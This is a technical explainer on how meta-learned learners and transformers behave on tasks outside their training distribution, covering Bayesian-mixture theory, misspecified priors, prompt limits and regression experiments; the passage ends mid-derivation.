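# How meta-learned learners behave on tasks outside their training distribution

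## What is a meta-learned learner, and when does a task lie outside its training distribution?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system, called a meta-learned learner, on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. It can often learn to solve a new maze or sort images in a new way from a handful of attempts or examples, where a conventionally trained system might need thousands. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the work on agents that learn this way from rewards appeared after 2016.

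Meta-training speeds up adaptation but can make a learner less general. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cook. A robot that has practised in many kitchens adapts quickly to the next one because it has learned what kitchens have in common. But meta-training also fits its way of learning to those kitchens. If they all kept their pots in cabinets, the robot might keep opening cabinets in a house where the pots hang from the ceiling.

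### The meta-training loop

In a smaller example, an agent (a program that acts and receives rewards) starts at the centre of a circle, with a goal it cannot see somewhere on the edge. At every step, its reward is minus its distance from the goal, so the reward rises as it gets closer. Each goal position is a separate task. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) divided the edge into four quarters, trained agents on goals in one quarter and tested them on goals in each of the four. The task distribution is the probability distribution from which goal positions are drawn during training. Suppose it only produces positions in the right-hand quarter.

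Meta-training repeats four steps. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set them out for systems that predict sequences, and they carry over to the circle with little change:

1. Wipe whatever the learner remembers of the previous task.
2. Draw a task: pick a goal position at random from the right-hand quarter and keep it secret from the agent.
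3. Let the agent gather data by walking about, using each reward to choose its next move.
4. Add up the rewards and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that fix how it behaves) so that attempts of this kind score higher in future.

After enough rounds of training, the weights encode a search strategy, even though the agent never receives a description of the task or of the distribution it was drawn from. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains, learners with memory pick up the regularities of a task distribution just by training on it.

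The outer loop is the slow process that changes the weights across tasks, and the inner loop is the fast adaptation within one task. The inner loop is the meta-learned learner. On the circle, it would first move right, then correct its course depending on whether the rewards improve faster towards the top or the bottom.

The inner learner can work differently from the process that trained it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on two-armed bandits, which are like pairs of slot machines with unknown odds. The odds drifted slowly in some episodes and jumped in others. With its weights frozen, the trained network still revised its estimates faster in the volatile episodes, so it had acquired a learning rate separate from the one its trainers had set. It also earned more than a standard learning rule with the best fixed rate.

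If the goal is now on the left of the circle, the agent's habit of setting off to the right, which helped before, wastes time. Xiong and colleagues note that such an agent may adapt more slowly than one with weaker expectations. An observer who sees it head right cannot tell at once whether it has lost its competence (capability misgeneralization) or is competently pursuing an unintended goal that fitted its training (goal misgeneralization).

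### Two designs: RL² and MAML

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the inner loop inside a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. At each step the network receives an observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A trial consists of several consecutive episodes of the same task. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins with a new task. Training maximises the reward over the whole trial, so a little exploration in the first episode is useful if it shortens the later ones.

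RL² is the standard example of a black-box meta-learner, one that adapts only through its memory or context. Its weights are fixed after training, so it must store anything it learns about its current task in its hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this split as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. In one experiment, Duan and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 configurations of small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 newly generated ones. In the best training run, the agent's successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, because it used what it had learned in the first.

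MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts by changing the weights themselves. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for a set of starting weights from which one or a few ordinary training steps would go a long way. Call the starting weights $\theta$ and the loss on task $i$ (a measure of error or, for an agent, minus the expected reward) $\mathcal{L}_i$. The inner and outer loops are then

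$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

The left-hand formula is the adaptation step, which uses a little data from the task to move the weights a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. The right-hand formula is the meta-training step, which changes the *starting* weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss of the *adapted* weights $\theta_i'$ on new data from the same task. A starting point can therefore be good even if it performs badly itself, provided a single step from it produces weights that perform well.

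On the circle, a MAML agent makes a few walks with its starting weights, takes a gradient step, and walks again with the new weights. The step follows the same rule whichever quarter contains the goal, whereas RL² learns how to use its experience entirely through meta-training. The two designs may well behave differently on tasks outside the training distribution.

### Language models as meta-learners

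Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can adapt much as RL² does, using the text in their input as memory. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 typically 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task, followed by a new case to complete, without changing its weights. They named this in-context learning and described it as the inner loop of meta-learning, with the model's original training on text as the outer loop. In a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its training, a distinction that matters mainly when the task is unfamiliar.

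Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) deliberately meta-trained a language model in *MetaICL*. They assembled 142 language datasets and tuned the model to learn from examples across a large set of tasks drawn from them. In ordinary pretraining, a model just predicts the next piece of text. Genewein and colleagues still call the leading models "implicitly meta-trained", because their training text comes from a huge and unknown variety of sources. A recipe and a court judgment follow different patterns, so a model that identifies the type of document from its first lines will predict the rest better.

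The statistics of the text also seem to matter. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) points to burstiness, the tendency of natural data to come in clusters. An unusual surname, for example, may appear many times in one news story and then not again for months. Attention to the preceding paragraphs helps much more with such a name than stored knowledge does. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments found that without many rare tokens, high burstiness and variety within classes, in-context learning emerges only after much more training, or never.

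Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a more general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-learning can arise unintentionally. If a learner with limited memory reads one endless stream of data, some memory state must eventually recur repeatedly. These recurrences divide the stream into segments, and each segment works like a new task with its own hidden starting conditions. The drawback, they noted, is that what such a system meta-learns is hard to control.

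### Why the result resembles a Bayesian mixture

For learners that predict sequences, theory pins down what meta-training ought to produce. The usual score is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what actually came next. Meta-training draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ (here $\theta$ stands for a task and no longer for weights) and then draws data from that task. The learner sees only the data. Its average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the overall frequencies of the data, pooled across all tasks. As Ortega and colleagues show, the best possible prediction $\pi^*$ of the next observation $x_t$, given the earlier observations $x_{<t}$, is therefore

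$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

This is a Bayesian mixture, in which each training task contributes a prediction weighted by that task's probability given the data so far. The weights start from the task prior, $P(\theta)$, and change as more data arrives. The network is not programmed to do this calculation, but it learns to approximate the result because no other strategy has a lower average loss.

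Coin tosses make a convenient check. If training draws each coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to a textbook rule: the probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. Ortega and colleagues meta-trained a small recurrent network on such coins and found that the pattern of its memory states closely resembled that of an exact counter of heads and tails.

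The result holds only if the network can represent the mixture, training comes close to the optimum, and the data come from a task in the mixture. A task outside the mixture violates the third condition even if the first two hold perfectly.

### Outside the support, or only rare

The support of a task distribution is the set of tasks to which it gives non-zero probability (or non-zero probability density, for a continuous quantity such as an angle). Xiong and colleagues define an out-of-distribution task strictly, as one with zero probability in training and non-zero probability in testing. For an agent trained only on goals in the right-hand quarter, every test goal on the left is out of distribution.

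Suppose instead that the lottery had placed one goal in a thousand at some particular spot on the left. That task is rare, but the mixture contains it, and the formula puts a ceiling on the cost of its rarity. The mixture's probability for any data is a sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the single term that belongs to the true task $\theta^*$. Taking logarithms, the extra loss over $t$ observations, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, satisfies

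$$\log P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta^*) - \log \pi^*(x_{\le t}) \;\le\; -\log P(\theta^*).$$

For a one-in-a-thousand task the right-hand side is about 10 bits, roughly the surprise of ten heads in a row from a fair coin. That is the total, however long the data run on, so the average cost per observation shrinks towards zero. If $P(\theta^*)$ is zero, the ceiling is infinite and the guarantee disappears. (The bound concerns prediction. An agent has to go and collect its evidence, and one that expects nothing on the left may never look there.)

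For real networks, the boundary between tasks inside and outside the training distribution is not sharp. Ortega and colleagues assume that a trained network matches the ideal mixture only for the most probable sequences. A task with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing among 100,000 training tasks, and a network that never trained on it may handle it no better than a task outside the support. So it makes sense to count tasks that training would almost never produce as "out of distribution", along with those it could never produce.

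A task can lie within the training distribution even if it never appeared in training. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a coin with a bias that never came up in training, although the training biases were spread uniformly. They would not call this task substantially novel, a term they reserve for tasks that demand behaviour different from anything in the training mixture. They add that for the largest language models it may be hard to say which tasks are substantially novel, since nobody can write down the distribution those models trained on.

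### Kinds of shift

Test tasks can differ from training tasks in several ways across experiments, and we can infer little about one kind of difference from results for another. Here is how these differences look on the circle.

| Kind of shift | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen task, same distribution | Goals drawn from the right-hand quarter | Another goal from that quarter |
| Parameter beyond the trained range | Goals in the right-hand quarter | A goal at the top or on the left |
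| New combination of known parts | All right-hand goals in still air; one of them also in wind | The other right-hand goals in wind |
| New task family | Reach a hidden goal | Run as far as possible in a hidden direction |
| New horizon or feedback | Two episodes, with a reward at every step | Five episodes, or a reward only near the goal |

The first row describes the ordinary test of meta-learning, in which the task is entirely within the training distribution. The new small mazes of Duan and colleagues are an example.

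Range shifts are the easiest to set up. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains on goals in a plane, with each coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5, and tests on goals out to 2 in every direction. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) similarly divides a box of target positions for a robot arm into 125 blocks and separates the middle 27 from the rest. A gap in the training tasks can also lie between trained values. For example, an agent trained on goals in the left and right quarters has never seen a goal at the top, which lies between them.

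*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates new combinations with friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values that never occurred together in training. A test with friction at 0.2 would be a range shift, because 0.2 is below the training range.

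A new task family changes the structure of the problem. Xiong and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the "half cheetah", to hold a target speed, then tested it on running as far as it could in a given direction. In their hardest setting, they replaced its body with that of a simulated ant. The change can be less visible. In another bandit experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always summed to one, so that a pull on either arm gave information about both. They then tested the agents on arms with unrelated probabilities. The task looked the same, but the rule that had made the agents efficient no longer held.

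A change of horizon differs from the other changes because the task itself may still be inside the support. Duan and colleagues trained with two episodes per maze and also tested with five. By the third episode, the hidden state is carrying a longer history than it ever did in training, and Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy on such long inputs depends on how well the network happens to generalize. A change of feedback can also hurt performance. An agent trained with a reward at every step uses small differences between rewards to work out which way to go. If the reward stays at zero until the agent is close to the goal, it has no such differences to use, even when the goal is in the quarter it was trained on.

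## What does a learned prior do with evidence that contradicts it?

Suppose meta-training has worked perfectly, so the learner predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture over its training tasks would. It updates correctly, so if it predicts badly on a task that contradicts its training, the cause is its prior over tasks. How badly it predicts depends mostly on whether that prior gave the true task a tiny probability or none.

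### Zero stays zero

Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability that the task gives to the data, then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

$$P(\theta \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta')}.$$

A task with $P(\theta)=0$ therefore keeps a posterior probability of zero whatever the data. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) applies this to language models. If a task had no probability in pretraining, an ideal in-context learner gives it none, however many examples the prompt contains. The learner can only mix the predictions of tasks that had some probability in pretraining.

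The probability still has to go somewhere. With repeated independent observations, each supported task gains or loses ground according to the average log-probability it gives to an observation. The task that comes out ahead has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p^*$:

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p^*(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

This is the extra log loss per observation from predicting with task $\theta$ instead of the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the distribution in the prior's support with the smallest divergence. The main conditions are that the prior puts enough probability close to that distribution and that the set of candidates is not too complex for the amount of data.

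Sometimes the nearest candidate is good enough. In one example, the learner fits a curve assuming that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The real errors do not, but the learner still recovers the right curve.

### A coin that the prior rules out

Take an ideal learner whose training coins came in two kinds, equally common. One kind lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.6. Now give it a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Since the coin is fair, the log-odds change on average by

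$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx 0.067 \text{ nats per flip}$$

Each flip adds an expected 0.067 nats to the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 coin over the 0.3 coin (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This is the difference between the two divergences, 0.087 for the 0.3 coin and 0.020 for the 0.6 coin. After 100 flips, the expected log-odds are about 6.7, or odds of about 800 to 1 in favour of a bias that the coin does not have. After 200 flips, the odds exceed 600,000 to 1.

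Individual runs vary a good deal. In about 14% of runs of 100 flips, a fair coin gives 44 heads or fewer, and the learner then favours 0.3. With more data, the drift outweighs this variation, and the learner converges to predicting heads with probability 0.6. Its extra loss is then 0.020 nats per flip for as long as the flips continue, whereas the *total* extra loss is bounded for a task inside the support.

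The posterior compares the tasks the prior supports only with each other. Odds of 800 to 1 mean that 0.6 explains the flips much better than 0.3 does, but 0.6 may still explain them poorly.

If the coin's true bias were about 0.447, the two candidates, 0.3 and 0.6, would be equally far from it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The log-odds between them would then have no drift, and the learner would swing between near-certainty of 0.3 and near-certainty of 0.6 without ever settling. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows more generally that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and that it need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

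### A coin that the prior makes unlikely

Now let the biases of the training coins follow a Beta(40, 10) distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. A learner with this prior behaves as if it had already watched 50 flips and counted 40 heads. Give it a coin with a bias of 0.2. The prior density there is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, but it is not zero. After $n$ flips the learner's expected estimate is

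$$\frac{40+0.2n}{50+n} = 0.2+\frac{30}{50+n}.$$

The estimate starts at 0.8, falls to 0.5 after 50 flips and reaches 0.26 after 450. It takes 2,950 flips to come within 0.01 of the true value. With a uniform prior, the estimate would average 0.21 after 50 flips. So the learner needs dozens of times as many flips to get close to the true value with the strong prior, but it still gets there.

The learner is also overconfident while its estimate is still moving toward the true bias. If 10 of the first 50 flips are heads, its posterior is Beta(50, 50), centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true bias is six standard deviations away. Although these flips contradicted the prior and moved the estimate a long way, the learner is slightly more certain than it was before the first flip.

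This kind of recovery extends beyond coins. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), the posterior concentrates on the true task if the pretraining prior gives that task positive density and the data meet some mild conditions, at a speed that depends on the prior. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a related result by Ma and colleagues for transformers that learn to fit curves. Their guarantee holds when the task distribution changes, as long as the new distribution stays within a certain chi-squared distance of the training prior. In its usual form, that distance is infinite if the new distribution includes tasks the prior rules out, so the guarantee covers only changes in how likely the tasks allowed by the prior are.

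In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) found a prior that covers every possibility for one family of problems. The learner sees a list of counts, each generated by its own hidden rate, and has to estimate the rates. For training, they drew a handful of possible rates at random from the allowed range and gave them random weights. They proved that an ideal learner trained this way does nearly as well as possible on any distribution of rates within the range, because the prior puts enough probability near every such distribution.

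### What a wrong prior costs an agent

An agent's actions affect how much reward it receives, whereas predicting a coin flip doesn't change how the coin lands. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) worked out how much reward an agent can lose because of a wrong prior when it uses Thompson sampling, a classic strategy for bandit problems. At each step the agent draws one task at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that task.

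Write $R(P,Q)$ for the expected total reward when tasks come from the distribution $P$ and the agent uses $Q$ as its prior. If tasks really come from $P$ but the agent has learned $P'$, then

$$|R(P,P)-R(P,P')| \;\le\; 2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot B.$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of actions the agent takes in each task, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to the same set of tasks. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

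Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that $B=1$, and the distance is 0.01. With ten actions per task, the agent loses at most 2 × 10² × 0.01 = 2 units of reward out of a possible 10. With 100 actions, the bound is 200, although no agent can lose more than 100. The bound stops being informative at 50 actions, where it equals the total possible reward.

The bound contains $H^2$ because the chance that the wrong prior changes an action and the loss that follows can each grow with $H$. At each step, the right and wrong posteriors differ by at most twice the distance between the priors, on average over what the agent might have seen so far. So the chance that the wrong prior changes an action is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ per step, or $2H\,\mathrm{TV}$ over the whole task. Once the actions diverge, the agent can lose up to $B$ on each of $H$ steps.

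Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that no general bound for Thompson sampling can do much better. They constructed a bandit with far more arms than the agent has time to try, only one of which usually pays well. An extra arm has a tiny probability $\epsilon$ of being the best, and pulling it reveals where the good arm is. An agent with the right prior tries the extra arm with probability of about $\epsilon$ at each step and then collects high rewards for the rest of the task. An agent whose prior leaves out that tiny probability never touches it. The distance between the two priors is just $\epsilon$, yet the second agent loses about $H^2\epsilon/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. (This holds for long horizons, provided $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/H$.)

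All these figures are averages over tasks drawn from $P$, so an agent that failed completely on one task in a hundred would lose only 0.1 units per ten-step task on average, well inside the bound. For a single task outside the support, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous at every horizon.

Meta-training should make an agent like RL² approach the best possible plan for its prior, which is not quite Thompson sampling, either. The bound for a perfect planner is milder. With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing $P$ by $P'$ changes the expected total reward of any fixed strategy by at most $H\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Applying this to the best plan for $P$ and again to the best plan for $P'$ shows that using the wrong plan loses at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. With 100 actions and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. For a single foreign task, this bound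 is vacuous too.

An older, more reassuring argument about long horizons holds that a Bayesian agent should eventually approach the best behaviour if its prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning any non-zero probability for the real task. Simchowitz and colleagues consider this uninformative for meta-learning because tasks tend to be short, as when a news site can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. The Beta(40, 10) learner's prior contains a grain of truth, but that would help little if the visitor left after 50 clicks.

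One of their simulations tested a prior that was badly wrong but gave every possible task some probability. There were 16 possible tasks, four with a probability of 9/40 each and twelve with a probability of 1/120 each. The misinformed agent treated all 16 as equally likely, so its prior was a total variation distance of 0.65 from the right one. Its first choice was spread over 16 arms, while an agent with the right prior chose among only four. But the rewards contained no noise, so an agent's posterior often identified the true task with certainty within the ten steps, and from then on the agent played the best arm.

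Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that an agent's actions sometimes fail to converge when its prior gives the true task zero probability. The task in the prior's support that lies closest to the truth can depend on which action the agent is taking, so the evidence from one action may favour a task for which a different action is best. A wrong prior can also keep an agent from ever gathering the data that would correct the prior.

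### Tasks that no prompt can reach

A prompt is also evidence, and its writer is trying to shift the model's posterior toward a target task. Genewein and colleagues used this idea to work out which tasks a prompt can elicit from a network with fixed weights. If the target is a single task with non-zero probability in pretraining, some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will concentrate an ideal predictor's posterior on it. If the target is substantially novel, such a sequence may not exist, and reaching the target may require changing the weights.

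They also found that prompting has a limit even on familiar tasks. Suppose a predictor was trained on coins of every bias, with a uniform prior, and should now behave as if each coin had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Training covered both biases. But no sequence of flips can turn the uniform prior into a posterior with two peaks, and longer prompts concentrate the posterior more tightly around a single bias. No prompt can therefore produce an even split between 0.2 and 0.8.

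Genewein and colleagues tested both cases on small networks, a transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). They trained each on sequences of 100 flips from coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searched for the best prefix of length six. When the target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, even the best of the 64 possible sequences of six flips did not reach the optimum. Six flips are weak evidence, and the estimates closest to 0.2 that they can give are 0.25 (one head and five tails) and 0.125 (six tails). A soft prompt, which is a prefix of freely adjustable vectors that need not correspond to any real token, did reach the optimum. It can push the network into states that no real flips would produce.

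When the target was the pair of coins, every kind of prefix failed, including soft prompts, and lengthening the prefix to 25 did not help. Retraining all the weights succeeded. On the transformer, so did LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network.

A prior broad enough to include every computable distribution would avoid these limits in principle. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt could steer a predictor with this prior arbitrarily close to any computable target. The prompt might have to be extremely long, though, and they left open whether a short one could suffice.

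Tong and colleagues suggest a more practical workaround, splitting an unsupported task into supported steps. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six-digit addition and then asked it for seven-digit sums. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit and one-digit additions. Another required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with it than when it answered directly. Errors add up across steps, so a single weak step can ruin the result. Someone must also supply the plan, since Tong and colleagues did not study how a model might find one.

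### When the posterior moves away from the nearest task

A reasonable prior does not guarantee convergence to the nearest supported task. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which it is not enough for the prior to put some probability in every neighbourhood of the nearest distribution. But Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved limit theorems for both wrong and right models without technical smoothness assumptions, if the logarithms of both the prior and the likelihood are concave (they curve downwards everywhere).

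A Bayesian learner can predict badly even when its prior gives substantial weight to the best available model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with a simple regression problem in which a fair coin toss determined the type of each data point. On heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ was noise around zero. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The learner considered polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumed that the noise had the same strength everywhere. The best candidate was a flat line at zero, but with 100 data points the learner gave more weight to wiggly curves and predicted badly. In the paper's larger experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the amount of data grew.

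Averaging causes this. Many wiggly curves that all pass close to (0, 0) can together imitate noise that vanishes at that point, although no single candidate can. The blend predicts better than the flat line by log loss but much worse by squared error. Meta-trained predictors usually learn from log loss, so a blend like this would score well on their training objective. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only cares about log loss, and that it remains to be seen how often the problem arises in real data.

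Their repair is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta\mid x_{\le t}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

In a tempered posterior, $\eta$ controls how much the data count. With $\eta=1$ it is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. SafeBayes chooses $\eta$ from the data. In the polynomial example, it set $\eta$ to about 0.4 and performed very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than standard Bayes.

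Tempering helps one of the coin learners slightly and hurts the other. With $\eta=0.4$, the learner whose prior includes only 0.3 and 0.6 would give odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of 0.6 after 100 fair flips, instead of 800 to 1. It is less sure of the wrong answer, but its prior still excludes the right one. The Beta(40, 10) learner would do worse with tempering, with an expected estimate of 0.63 after 50 flips instead of 0.50, and 0.33 after 450 instead of 0.26. Tempering gives the data less weight, which is the wrong remedy if the prior needs correcting.

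A network may also temper its posterior by accident. Cannella and colleagues showed that when a certain simple kind of ideal transformer is trained on inputs of length $n$ and then given a longer input of length $n_{\text{test}}$, it behaves as if $\eta$ were $n/n_{\text{test}}$, so it never uses more than $n$ observations' worth of evidence. Their experiments on a real transformer, trained on inputs of length 512, came close to this pattern. If the Beta(40, 10) learner behaved the same way after training on sequences of 100 flips, its estimate after 450 flips would be 0.40 instead of 0.26, and more flips would not improve it.

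### Real networks

On familiar tasks, trained networks can come very close to the Bayesian ideal. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a small transformer with the exact Bayesian answer on regression tasks. The gap between them essentially vanishes after three or four examples, and it also shrinks with more pretraining. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cautions that a good average loss does not by itself establish Bayesian behaviour.

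The average matters because the cases of interest here are rare in training. Under the Beta(40, 10) prior, fewer than one training sequence in a billion would have 10 heads or fewer in its first 50 flips. Genewein and colleagues trained their coin networks on 256,000 sequences. That many Beta(40, 10) sequences would almost certainly include none like this, so a network trained on them would have the same training loss whether its estimate recovered as Bayes' rule prescribes, recovered faster or stayed at 0.8. A fair coin is a less extreme case for the learner whose prior allows only 0.3 and 0.6, because a 0.6 coin gives 50 heads or fewer in about 3% of runs of 100. A real network's training would include such runs, so we can be more confident that it would make the same mistake as the ideal learner.

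Sometimes the evidence is impossible under every task in the prior's support, and Bayes' rule leaves the posterior undefined. This can happen to the agent described earlier, whose training goals all lay in the right-hand quarter of a circle, if the goal is now on the far left. The agent takes a small step to the right and its reward falls. With noise-free rewards, every goal in the support would have made the reward rise, so the observation has probability zero under each of them and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues handle such histories by allowing the posterior to be any distribution. A trained network still acts, and its behavior depends on how its weights generalize. It can even do better than exact Bayesian inference, since some transformers solve tasks that an exact Bayesian learner for the same training set could never identify.

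## When do transformers learn tasks unlike those they were trained on?

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented tasks so that they know exactly which tasks are new to the model. In most of these experiments, a prompt lists inputs $x$ with their outputs $y$ and ends with a new input, whose output the transformer has to predict. The simplest tasks are linear, with $y = w\cdot x$, sometimes plus noise. The task is the coefficient vector $w$, which is hidden from the transformer and changes from one prompt to the next. Since the researchers choose the distribution of $w$, they can work out what an ideal Bayesian learner would predict and compare the transformer's predictions with that.

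### The number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression tasks whose coefficient vectors came from a fixed list, and varied the length of the list. They drew the list's eight-coefficient vectors from a normal distribution, then tested the transformers on fresh vectors from the same normal distribution. Training used only the vectors on the list, so every fresh vector was, strictly speaking, outside the support of the training distribution.

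They compared the transformers with two formulas. One, the list predictor, is the Bayesian mixture over the listed vectors, so no predictor does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero. It is the best predictor when the task vector can be any draw from the normal distribution.

With up to 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the list predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, and with tens of thousands they were nearly optimal on new tasks. The list predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss, was still much worse on new tasks at that point, so the transformers became good at new tasks because they did not reach that loss.

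Too little training could also explain this, so Raventós and colleagues gave the transformers more prompts per task. The extra prompts brought the transformers closer to the list predictor when the list had up to about 16,000 tasks, and closer to ridge regression when it had about 33,000 or more. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, and training it four times as long did not change that threshold.

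Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) later found the same proportionality in linear attention, a simplified transformer layer that can be solved exactly. For very long prompts, the transition in this model comes when the number of tasks equals the number of coefficients. The thresholds Raventós and colleagues measured were about 2,000 times higher, so the theory explains how the threshold grows better than it explains its size.

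The general solution may also be easier to learn. In the toy language of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), each document draws from 32 symbols according to one of 512 hidden topics. For a document on an unfamiliar topic, the best prediction is the add-one rule from the coin example, extended to 32 outcomes. A one-layer transformer approaches this rule early in training. It specialises in the 512 topics only after training on more tokens than the data-generating process has parameters, about 16,000. This suggests that enough further training might undo the general solution. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, though longer training might have produced one.

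### A missing region

Raventós and colleagues trained on vectors scattered over the whole region that the test vectors came from. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues left out an entire region. They used vectors of ten coefficients with length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They chose one point on the sphere as the pole, $v$, and trained only on vectors within an angle $\varphi$ of it. The training region is a spherical cap, which is a hemisphere when $\varphi$ is 90° and the whole sphere when $\varphi$ is 180°.

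They trained twelve transformers, one for each cap size from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per prompt. They tested each one on bands 5° wide, from the pole to the opposite side of the sphere. The transformers trained on narrower caps were accurate inside the cap and increasingly wrong outside it. Those trained on caps of about 120° or more had low and nearly equal error in every band, including the one around the opposite pole. Adding noise with variance 0.25 to the outputs raised this threshold to about 135°.

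In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere's surface, because most of the surface is close to the equator. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, but Goddard and colleagues still found the transition near 120°, so the share of tasks covered cannot fully explain it. Any cap wider than a hemisphere also contains the exact opposite of each vector it leaves out, so the transformer has been trained on every missing task with the sign of the outputs reversed. This might help, but it would suggest a threshold of 90°. Networks with two, three and ten layers all showed the transition at about the same angle.

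### Why a Bayesian learner cannot cross the gap

For squared error, the best prediction for a new input $x$ is $\hat w\cdot x$, where $\hat w$ is the average of all vectors in the cap, weighted by their posterior probability. Every vector $w$ in the cap has length 1 and lies within $\varphi$ of the pole, so $w\cdot v \ge \cos\varphi$. The average must obey the same limit:

$$\hat w\cdot v=\int_{\text{cap}} (w\cdot v)\,p(w\mid\text{data})\,dw\;\ge\;\cos\varphi .$$

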